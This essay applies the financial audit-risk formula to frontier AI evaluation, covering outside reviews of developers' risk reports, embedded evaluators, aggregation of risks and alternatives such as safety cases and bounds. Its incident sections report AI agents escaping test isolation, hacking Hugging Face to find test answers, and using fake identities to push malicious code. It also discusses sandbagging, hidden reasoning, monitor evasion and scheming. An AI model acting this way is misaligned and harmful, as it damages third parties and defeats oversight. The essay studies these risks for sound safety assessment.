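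The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would help them do harm unnoticed. The next three concern whether the models are misaligned, and include the claim that unknown, severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". These claims are about inherent risk, although some of their support comes from testing. Two more claims are about controls. Anthropic considers its safeguards likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. For unknown misalignment across all of a model's behaviour, it claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely".

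A reader can't multiply verbal ratings like "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons for that rating, two worded as "unlikely" and two as only "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But two of them are experience with earlier models and an alignment assessment of the current ones, and if both rely on the same kinds of test, a blind spot in those tests would weaken both.

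Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the increase.

In October, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside assessment of this part of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public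 evidence suggested. An outsider who estimated control risk from the public version would therefore probably have set it too low.

In the audit formula, a low product can come from any of the factors, and the product alone doesn't show which. The invented figures below describe two developers who both report a risk of 0.3%, before any allowance for testing. One relies on its model being too weak to cause a catastrophe, and the other relies on its safeguards:

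| | Relies on weak model | Relies on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model is capable of causing catastrophe | 2% | 50% |
| Model is misaligned, if capable | 30% | 30% |
| Safeguards fail, if both are true | 50% | 2% |
| Risk now | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Risk if the first figure rises to 80% | 12% | 0.48% |

The first developer's risk rises fortyfold with a more capable model, even though its safeguards and training are no worse. The second developer's risk rises by 60%, which may be an underestimate because a more capable model might also be better at evading the safeguards. In METR's view, Anthropic in July was more like the first developer.

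According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the safety case for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 already depended on the models being poor at long tasks and at hiding their reasoning. Since then, Anthropic's models have become much better at long tasks and, for Mythos 5.1, at controlling their written reasoning. METR's agreement about the July models therefore can't be extended to later ones without reassessing their capabilities.

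Limited capability was also less clear in another part of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had become too easy to show whether they had. The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before catastrophe is likely. But an outsider still can't tell whether the inherent risk of crossing that threshold was nearer 20% or 80%.

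Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal report. They weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher level of risk. Their review therefore has a detection risk too, which limits how much we can rely on their agreement.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders have been getting better access, though they started with little. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. Such information is some evidence about capability but much weaker evidence about whether the safeguards work from day to day.

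Evaluators can learn more about control risk from inside a developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. A METR researcher also spent several weeks at Anthropic testing its monitoring of agents, according to a June progress report by METR (2026).

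The 2026 proposals for embedded assessments, including Apollo Research's, would make such access routine. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that evaluators cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. It also recommends that the work be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. Continuous access would help evaluators catch safeguards that stop working without anyone noticing, because an evaluator who visits for two weeks could easily miss an eleven-month gap if nobody checked the old records.

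In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Akinai (2026), a Japanese news report on the announcement, says that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

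*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison with banking, arguing that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparably close ties to a client would generally have a conflict of interest. These are fair objections to treating METR as a regulator. They matter less if the aim is to get a better estimate of control risk, because if an evaluator plants 200 harmful actions and publishes how many the monitor caught, that number is useful even if the evaluator is friendly with the company.

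Estimating inherent risk and control risk depends on published evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should focus on producing concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers could then judge the evaluators as well as the company. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, accepts that companies will need to redact some of the evidence.

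METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first high-access study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its broadest conclusions about risk, though METR could share the conclusions themselves freely. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have drawn a different conclusion from it. Financial auditors also keep their working papers private, but they follow common standards, and in the United States the PCAOB inspects their work. No one yet inspects the work of frontier model evaluators, so a reader who wants a figure for control risk has to take the evaluator's judgement largely on trust.

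## Which failures fall outside the product?

The product can understate the danger even when all three factors are correct, because some failures don't depend on them. If nobody has listed a hazard, nobody calculates a product for it. A model can do damage before its evaluation is over, a developer can ignore a bad result, and a system can cause harm while working as its developer claims. Adding a factor can account for some of these failures. The others need separate estimates, which the developer then has to combine with the product.

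### Hazards that nobody listed

Evaluators can't estimate how often a test misses a hazard unless they have a test, and they can't build one until somebody thinks of the hazard. The formula still works if they have named the hazard but not tested for it, because detection risk is then 1. For the water company, the product would be 0.30 × 0.50 × 1, or 15%. If nobody has named the hazard, there are no factors to estimate, and anyone who adds up the developer's list of risks treats its risk as zero.

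A case between these two occurred at OpenAI in 2025, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that the company didn't catch this before release because its offline evaluations generally looked good and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the evaluations used to decide on deployment tracked it. Some expert testers did report that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

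Sycophancy is a tendency, not a dangerous capability, but developers could overlook a capability in the same way. OpenAI at least had a name for the problem, so it could have recorded a detection risk close to 1. The testers' unease also shows that letting people explore a model without a checklist is useful if someone follows up on what they notice.

Adding another factor can't fix this omission, because a hazard missing from the list doesn't change the product for any hazard on it. The developer needs a separate allowance for unlisted hazards. It could estimate one by checking how many of its past serious incidents were on its list beforehand. If the list had covered eight of the last ten, the developer might add a quarter to its total for listed hazards. This estimate would be crude, since the next surprise may be nothing like the earlier ones. Srivastava requires evaluators using R-BED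 to disclose unobserved pathways, but they can only disclose that such pathways may exist.

### Harm during testing

The formula assumes that any harm comes after the evaluation, so it leaves out harm done during the evaluation. Improvements made after release fit that assumption, and evaluators can allow for them with a wider safety margin.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which AI agents try to exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to their test tasks. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

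Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

The agents could have broken into Hugging Face even if the evaluation had missed nothing. Detection risk would then have been zero, which would have made the product zero too.

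The control risk for a public product is also a poor guide to what could happen in a test. OpenAI ran these evaluations without many of the safeguards it gives customers. It later found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident the same month, which it disclosed on August 4, according to Cyber Daily. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute had seven models attack two simulated networks, in 122 runs altogether, to compare the networks. In 10 of those runs, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

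In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't escape from their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

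Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with such actions were Mythos 5's, out of its 43. That 21% isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model does this, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI also can't yet tell how far the agents treated the situation as fictional.

Both incidents involved tasks that were very hard or seemed impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. At AISI, errors in some of the instructions led agents to conclude that they couldn't succeed within the rules, but some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions. Evaluators need hard tasks to find the limits of a model's ability, so they can't avoid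 this problem by making every task easy.

In July, Axios quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, as concluding from such cases that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." That is too strong for misuse, since an outsider with an ordinary account can't use the model to attack the water company until it is public. It better describes the danger from a model that acts on its own. A developer that assesses only its public releases would have left out OpenAI's research model.

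The developer can treat testing as a separate threat pathway with its own three factors. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model acts outside the limits of a test, a 25% chance that the isolation fails if it does, and a 20% chance that live monitoring then doesn't stop the model in time. The product for this pathway is 1%. Adding the 3% product for the water company gives a combined risk of at most 4%.

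Keeping the two separate also shows when a change to the test lowers one but raises the other. Suppose the evaluators open the test to the internet, which cuts the detection risk for the water company from 20% to 10% but raises the risk from testing from 1% to 4%. The product for the water company falls from 3% to 1.5%, but the upper limit on the combined risk rises from 4% to 5.5%.

Evaluators can reduce this trade-off by monitoring the model in ways that don't weaken it. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

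Detection helps here only if it comes in time. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' activity had begun three days earlier. AISI is now building monitors that can block an action during a test, and on October 1 it published an update on its security changes and the work that remains. The risk may be growing in the meantime. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

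### Findings that nobody acts on

The product assumes that the developer deals with every hazard the evaluation finds, but developers don't always act on warnings.

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs well before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. It concedes that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response.

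Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of the incident. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, so their review didn't cover how staff handled the warnings in May and June.

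The formula needs a small change to allow for this. Let a be the probability that the developer leaves the hazard in place after the evaluation finds it. The hazard survives if the evaluation misses it, or if the evaluation finds it and the developer doesn't fix it:

Risk = IR × CR × (DR + (1 − DR) × a)

It would be wrong to add a as a fourth factor. With a at 10%, that would lower the product for the water company from 3% to 0.3%, as if ignoring findings made the model safer. The correct figure is 4.2%. The table shows the corrected product for the original evaluation and for a much better one:

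| Chance that the developer doesn't act (a) | DR = 20% | DR = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 9.0% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Better tests help much less if the developer may not act on the results. With a detection risk of 1% and a 10% chance that the developer doesn't act on a finding, about nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from hazards that the evaluation found. The chance of inaction doesn't affect the posterior risk after a clean result, because that figure covers only models that passed. A developer could therefore publish an accurate posterior risk for those models while also releasing models that failed.

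The best evidence about inaction is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center. The researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings and classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

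Of those findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and attributed it to the finding. They found no such response in 154 of the 179 cases (86%). They found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

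The 86% measures the public record, so it isn't an estimate of a. A company may fix a problem quietly, or announce a new filter without crediting the evaluator who prompted it. Developers may also respond differently to their own tests before a release, as OpenAI did when it tightened security around Astra. If a were 86%, the corrected product for the water company would be 13.3%, not much better than with no evaluation. The study shows that outsiders usually can't verify that the risk is lower than this, though it doesn't establish that the risk is so high.

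Outside evaluators also have little power to make companies respond. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." The Belfer Center researchers suggest formal procedures for response and follow-up, like those in the food, drug and finance industries. The embedded assessments that GovAI recommends would also help if evaluators could publish their findings without the developer's permission.

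A developer can lower *a* by deciding in advance what staff must do when an alarm goes off. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff who remain unsure pause the activity, whereas in June the evaluation continued.

### Harm from a system that works as claimed

A company can publish accurate accounts and go bankrupt the next year. The auditor's clean opinion would still be correct, because it was about the accounts and not the business. Similarly, a developer can be right that its model falls below every capability threshold, and the model can still do harm.

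R-BED separates harm caused by a system's intended behaviour from harm that begins with a technical failure and from misuse. For a system that meets every claim made for it, Srivastava calculates the expected loss as the probability that its intended behaviour causes harm, multiplied by the average severity of that harm. The calculation includes no probability of failure because nothing has failed. Testing the claims more thoroughly doesn't reduce this risk, so evaluators need evidence about the consequences of the intended behaviour.

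The AISI incident is a partial example. The institute's test environment was supposed to keep the agents out of its other systems, and it did. The agents targeted people outside through an internet connection they had permission to use. This behaviour wasn't intended, but an audit of whether the environment kept the agents out of AISI's other systems would have found no failure.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a much larger and more speculative case, in which people hand over so many important decisions to AI systems that they gradually lose any realistic way of taking them back. This could happen without a sudden disaster, even if each system does its job well. The paper stresses that delegation alone doesn't lead to this outcome, since people may still be able to replace the systems and reverse the arrangement.

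Multiplying the factors is the wrong way to account for harm that doesn't require a dangerous capability. If an AI model is certainly below its threshold, inherent risk is zero, and so is the product. Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying every risk factor together for this reason, since a zero result is justified only if harm on that pathway requires every factor. An attack that depends on a dangerous capability meets that condition, but harm from ordinary use doesn't, so the developer has to assess that harm separately.

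### How bad the harm would be

The product is a probability, so it doesn't distinguish a 1% chance of losing an afternoon's work from a 1% chance of a city losing its water supply. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to distinguish degrees of severity more than an auditor does, because an auditor's opinion is only about whether the accounts are materially wrong.

Adding more factors to the product can partly fix this. For misuse, R-BED multiplies the probability that someone attempts an attack, the probability that the attempt succeeds despite the controls, and the average severity of a successful attack. In the water company example, suppose there is a 10% chance that someone carries out the attack if all three failures occur, and that the average attack costs $50 million. The expected loss is 0.03 × 0.10 × $50 million, or $150,000. Srivastava cautions that the chance of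 an attempt isn't fixed, because attackers respond to the system and its safeguards.

The severity also has to be the average for the cases that get through. If those cases mostly involve models barely over the threshold, a developer who used the average for all capable models would overstate the expected loss.

A bigger problem is that a small chance of catastrophe can have the same expected loss as a larger chance of moderate damage. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $150 billion also has an expected loss of $150,000. The water company could insure itself against a $50 million attack, but few institutions could absorb a $150 billion loss.

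R-BED therefore distinguishes expected loss from stressed loss and tail loss. Stressed loss is the loss in a specified scenario that is severe but plausible, such as a shared component failing everywhere at once. It needs no probability, because it is used to check whether the organisation could withstand the scenario. Tail loss measures the worst outcomes, for example as the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. Srivastava allows a figure for tail loss only if it can be calculated from a defensible distribution of losses, which almost certainly doesn't exist for catastrophes caused by frontier models.

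Some harms have no natural unit, and Srivastava advises against inventing one. An evaluator can instead estimate the probability that the harm reaches a stated level. If 5% of attacks on the water company would cut off the supply for more than a week, the chance of such an outage is 0.03 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.015%. This is still a valid product of conditional probabilities. The developer can repeat the calculation for several levels of harm, which keeps the worst outcomes visible.

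### Adding up many pathways

A release exposes people to every threat pathway at once, so the developer has to combine the pathways' separate risk figures. Suppose a release has twenty pathways, each with a posterior risk of 1%. The chance that at least one contains an uncontrolled hazard depends on how much the risks overlap.

If the pathways are independent, the chance that all twenty are safe is 0.99^20, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one hazard. If they always fail together, the chance is only 1%. The highest possible figure is 20%, for the case where no two ever fail together. In general,

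largest single risk ≤ P(at least one hazard) ≤ sum of the risks

The pathways' failures are probably somewhat dependent, since they involve the same model and often the same filters. For example, suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the model sandbags on every test and exposes all twenty hazards, and that otherwise each pathway independently has a 0.5% chance of failing. Each pathway still has a risk of about 1%.

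| How the pathways are related | At least one hazard | All twenty hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Always fail together | 1% | 1% |
| Partly share a cause | 10% | 0.5% |
| Independent | 18% | Almost 0% |
| Never fail together | 20% | 0% |

Within a single pathway, a common cause usually makes the product of separately estimated risks too low. Across pathways, it makes the chance of at least one hazard lower than under independence, but the chance of several at once far higher. The average number of hazards is about 0.2 in every row, so if losses add up, the expected loss is the same however the pathways are related. The relationship does affect the expected loss if two disasters at once are more than twice as bad as one, for instance because the same emergency teams have to deal with both.

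Multiplying the risks across pathways would be a serious mistake, because the product is the chance that every pathway fails, and only if the pathways are independent. A developer who doesn't know how the pathways are related should report the sum of the risks as an upper bound. Srivastava gives the same advice for expected losses when the overlap is unknown.

The total risk across pathways can be high. The posterior risk for the water company was 3.9%, and twenty pathways like it would give a 55% chance of at least one hazard if they were independent, with an upper bound of 79%. To guarantee a total of no more than 1%, the developer would have to reduce the risk from each pathway to 0.05%. If it relied on testing alone, each evaluation could miss the capability only about one time in 430, instead of one time in five.

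A developer can also make the risk from each pathway look smaller by dividing its pathways more finely. One pathway with a 10% risk could become ten with 1% each, although the model is no safer. A claim that no pathway exceeds 1% therefore means little unless the developer also publishes the number of pathways and an upper bound for the total.

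## How else can residual risk be stated?

An evaluator can state residual risk as a degree of belief, a structured argument, a list of assumptions, an upper bound or a word such as "low". None of these makes a weak evaluation stronger, but several show how much the evaluator doesn't know. A single figure such as the 3.9% for the water company doesn't show that, because an evaluator could arrive at it after testing hundreds of similar models or by guessing all three inputs.

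### Belief functions

With ordinary probabilities, the chance of a hazard and the chance of no hazard must add up to 1. Someone with no evidence and someone with strong evidence on both sides may therefore both answer "50%". Auditing researchers proposed belief functions as a remedy because these can leave part of the total uncommitted.

Srivastava and Liu (2003) review this work in *Applications of Belief Functions in Business Decisions*. (Rajendra Srivastava is not the Srivastava who wrote R-BED.) In their example, an auditor thinks a company's managers are honest and knows that earlier accounts had no errors. This is weak evidence that the new accounts are right, and no evidence that they are wrong. The auditor gives a weight of 0.2 to "right", 0 to "wrong" and 0.8 to "right or wrong". The weights, written m, must add up to 1.

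The belief in a statement A is the total weight of the evidence that implies it. Its plausibility is the total weight that is compatible with it:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every B contained in A

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

In the example, the belief that the accounts are wrong is 0 and the plausibility is 0.8. An auditor who used probabilities and gave "right" 0.2 would have to give "wrong" 0.8, even though no evidence points to an error.

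Belief functions also make sense of the PCAOB's example, where inherent risk is 1.0. As a probability, that figure means an error is certain. Fukukawa and Mock, in *Auditors' Evidence Evaluation and Aggregation Using Beliefs and Probabilities*, find it more reasonable to read 1.0 as a plausibility, which means only that the auditor has no evidence yet that the accounts are right. According to Srivastava and Liu, the whole audit formula can use plausibilities. If all the evidence is favourable, the final plausibility of an error is the product of the separate plausibilities.

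For the water company, the evidence about the model's abilities would support "no uncontrolled hazard" with a weight of 0.70, the evidence about the safeguards with 0.50, and the clean evaluation with 0.80. The uncommitted parts are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, which multiply to 0.03. The evaluator could report a belief of 0.97 that there is no uncontrolled hazard, a belief of 0 that there is one, and 0.03 uncommitted. The 3% measures only how much of the evaluator's belief the evidence leaves uncommitted, so a regulator can't read it as how often models like this one would turn out to be dangerous.

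An evaluator who knew nothing about inherent risk would leave all of that weight uncommitted, and the plausibility of a hazard would be 1.0 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 10%. With ordinary probabilities, an inherent risk of 1.0 gave a posterior risk of 50%.

Evidence can also point towards a hazard, as the plant biology exercise did for Claude Mythos 5. Srivastava and Mock, in *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence*, extend the method to such cases. Suppose a clean benchmark result gives a weight of 0.80 to "the model lacks the capability" and leaves 0.20 uncommitted. A near-success by red-teamers gives 0.30 to "the model has it" and leaves 0.70 uncommitted. Multiplying the weights puts 0.80 × 0.30, or 0.24, on a contradiction. The method discards that part and divides the rest by 0.76. The result is 0.74 for "lacks it", 0.08 for "has it" and 0.18 uncommitted, so the plausibility of the capability is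 26%. The evaluator should also report the discarded 0.24, so readers know that the two results conflicted.

Belief functions don't solve the problem of common causes. The usual rule for combining evidence assumes that the pieces are independent of each other, and the missing tasks about industrial systems would mislead an evaluator equally whether they used belief functions or probabilities. The weights are also hard to check, because no record of outcomes could show that 0.2 should have been 0.3.

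Fukukawa and Mock tested whether the format changes auditors' judgments. They gave 48 auditors from large Japanese firms the same case and asked some for beliefs and the others for probabilities. After the researchers converted the beliefs into probabilities, the two groups' risk assessments didn't differ significantly. On one item, more of the auditors using probabilities treated favourable evidence as unfavourable or worthless, but the difference was only marginally significant. So the main advantage of belief functions is that readers can see the uncommitted part.

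### Safety cases

A safety case breaks a claim about safety into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965. Developers are supposed to maintain a case for as long as the system exists. For the water company, the main claim would be that an outsider with an ordinary account can't use the model to break in.

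Goemans and colleagues (2024) produced a template for an inability argument about cyber risk, which argues that a model is too weak to do the harm. Its two main claims are that the model wouldn't help people carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used the template to find out whether a developer could attach a probability to such an argument.

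Evaluators can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the second part relies on a plan to take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. The developer has one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to switch the model off. Barrett and colleagues gave these steps illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. They also allowed for doubt about four linking assumptions, and multiplying all seven probabilities gave an overall confidence of 0.2. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero. To reach 95% by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, which make up only a small fragment of the full case.

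Harm requires every layer to fail, so the audit formula multiplies the layers' chances of failure, and adding a layer reduces the risk. Adding a claim to a safety case like this one instead reduces confidence in the conclusion, because the conclusion requires every claim to be true and the case multiplies the claims' chances of being true.

Evaluators need both calculations, because each factor in the audit formula depends on other claims. Suppose an evaluation of the water company pathway misses 5% of capable models if four things are true: the tasks resemble the real network, the evaluators elicit as much as the attacker could, the model isn't sandbagging, and the scoring software recognises success. If the evaluators are 95% confident of each, and the four are independent, there is an 81% chance that all four are true. If the evaluation always misses the capability when any of them is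 false, detection risk is 0.81 × 0.05 + 0.19, or 23%.

A developer can also include a probability in the claim, such as "the risk on this pathway is at most 3%", and then give its confidence in the argument for that claim. Readers need both numbers. If the developer is 80% confident in the argument, and the risk would be 15% if the argument were wrong, the overall risk could be as high as 5.4%.

If confidence in each assumption is multiplied together, a developer who writes out twenty assumptions gets a lower figure than one who writes out five and leaves the rest unstated. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method Barrett and colleagues used, let assessors raise the figure by hand to correct for this, but that makes it more subjective. They also advise caution about using absolute probabilities at all. Barrett and colleagues tried having language models act as a panel of experts to estimate the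 probabilities, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily correct.

More recent work has relied less on numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. DeepMind argued that the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its situation to do this, and that it lacked at least one.

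The reviewers rated the evidence on a five-step verbal scale, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack that stealth in actual use. They gave no point estimates because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main dispute was about whether the tests measured the right thing. They also couldn't assess the residual risk, because some objections to the argument were unanswered.

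*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) has a similar gap. Its example safety case, for "RobotCorp", was too immature to produce figures for confidence or remaining doubt, and nobody had yet gathered the evidence for its new claims about controls.

### Declared assumptions

An evaluator can also report the test result together with everything that has to be true for the result to be reassuring. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to require this, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. For an existing model, they list three main assumptions, which would look like this for the water company:

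- The evaluators have considered every route into the network that the attacker could find.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real attack.
- The evaluators have brought out at least as much ability as the attacker could.

The second assumption is easy to get wrong. If the test requires the model to exploit flaws in control software, a model that fails might still write an email that tricks an engineer into revealing a password. The failure is reassuring only if the attack requires the skill being tested.

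Barnett and Thiergart think these assumptions are easier to justify for misuse than for a model acting on its own, which might find routes that people would miss. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability for evaluators to catch them.

Under their proposal, regulation could stop development if the developer doesn't justify its assumptions adequately, even if the evaluation found nothing. A regulator would still have to decide what counts as adequate, and the list doesn't show how large the risk is. But an outside expert can dispute one assumption without accepting or rejecting the whole assessment, which is hard to do with a figure of 3.9%.

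### Bounds and abstention

R-BED requires evaluators to report an upper bound or openly abstain, which suits those who have some numbers but not enough for an estimate. Srivastava also requires them to set the highest tolerable failure rate before the test. They then mark a claim about that rate as "supported" only if the upper bound on the measured rate does not exceed the tolerable rate.

Suppose the evaluators of the water company pathway decide in advance to test the claim that a filter fails against at most 1% of attacks. If they run 299 independent attacks and see no failures, the claim is supported at 95% confidence. If they run only 200 and see no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5%, so the claim is "unresolved". Under R-BED, a developer can't fully deploy a system while a claim connected to a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. An evaluator who ran too few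 tests therefore can't present the absence of failures as a pass.

The same approach works for the whole pathway. Suppose the evaluators can defend only upper bounds of 60% for inherent risk, 70% for control risk and 40% for detection risk. The product is then at most 17%, and the posterior risk, which also counts the harmless models that pass, is at most 26%. If the evaluators are 95% sure of each bound, they can be at least 85% sure that all three hold. If they set no bound on inherent risk, the posterior risk could be as high as 70%, the bound on control risk alone.

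A developer would rather report an estimate of 3.9% than a bound of 26%, but the bound is easier to defend. It can still be falsely precise, because a bound like Kaur's, calculated from the number of clean prompts, covers sampling risk and would be much too low if the model were sandbagging. Srivastava accepts that a record can satisfy every R-BED rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. R-BED also sets a review date for evidence and requires a new assessment after relevant changes to the system, so an old bound doesn't automatically apply to a new model.

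### What developers report

Anthropic states its overall conclusions as verbal categories. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) described the risk from misaligned autonomous actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage "Very low but not negligible". OpenAI also used a category when it concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold.

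When Anthropic changed its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, readers couldn't tell whether the risk had risen by a tenth or tenfold. Anthropic had also mixed up the two ratings in its June system card for Mythos 5, and on June 25 it corrected the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Numbers can be misprinted too, but without a published range for each word, readers couldn't work out from the evidence which rating was right.

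Reviewers can also agree on the word used to rate a risk while having doubts about the argument, which the word alone doesn't show. METR (2026) agreed with the rating for Opus 4.6 but thought several of the claims supporting it were weak without more analysis and experiments.

Anthropic does give more detail beneath the overall ratings. One of its risk reports assesses eight named pathways for misalignment, including poisoning the training data of future models and sabotaging decisions inside governments. Anthropic also sometimes states its confidence separately, which is more informative than a rating of "low" alone. An article on the investor site Webull reports that the company rated the risk from automated research as low but was less confident than before.

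Some of the most useful numbers are counts rather than probabilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that during the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, about 50,000 people had access through human feedback platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. An investigator with access to the logs could check those figures, and anyone estimating control risk could use them.

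Research on auditors doesn't settle whether words or numbers are better. Fukukawa and Mock cite one study in which auditors assessed control risk as lower when they used numbers, and agreed with one another more when they used categories. In a study of inherent risk, auditors agreed more when they used numbers. A developer could use both by publishing the range of probabilities that each word stands for.

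The table compares the formats. The entries for the water company are hypothetical:

| Format | Statement about the water company | Can outsiders check it? | Does it show ignorance? | Does it resist false precision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior risk | "3.9% after a clean result" | Only if they have the inputs | No | No |
| Belief function | "Belief in a hazard 0%, plausibility 3%" | Hardly | Yes | Partly, but someone must choose the weights |
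| Safety case | A chain of claims with evidence for each | Yes, if the evidence is public | Yes, if it lists open objections | Yes, unless it ends in one percentage |
| Declared assumptions | "No sign of the capability, if these three things are true" | Yes, one at a time | Yes | Yes, but it gives no size |
| Bound or abstention | "At most 26%", or "we can't say" | Yes, if they can see how it was derived | Yes | Mostly |
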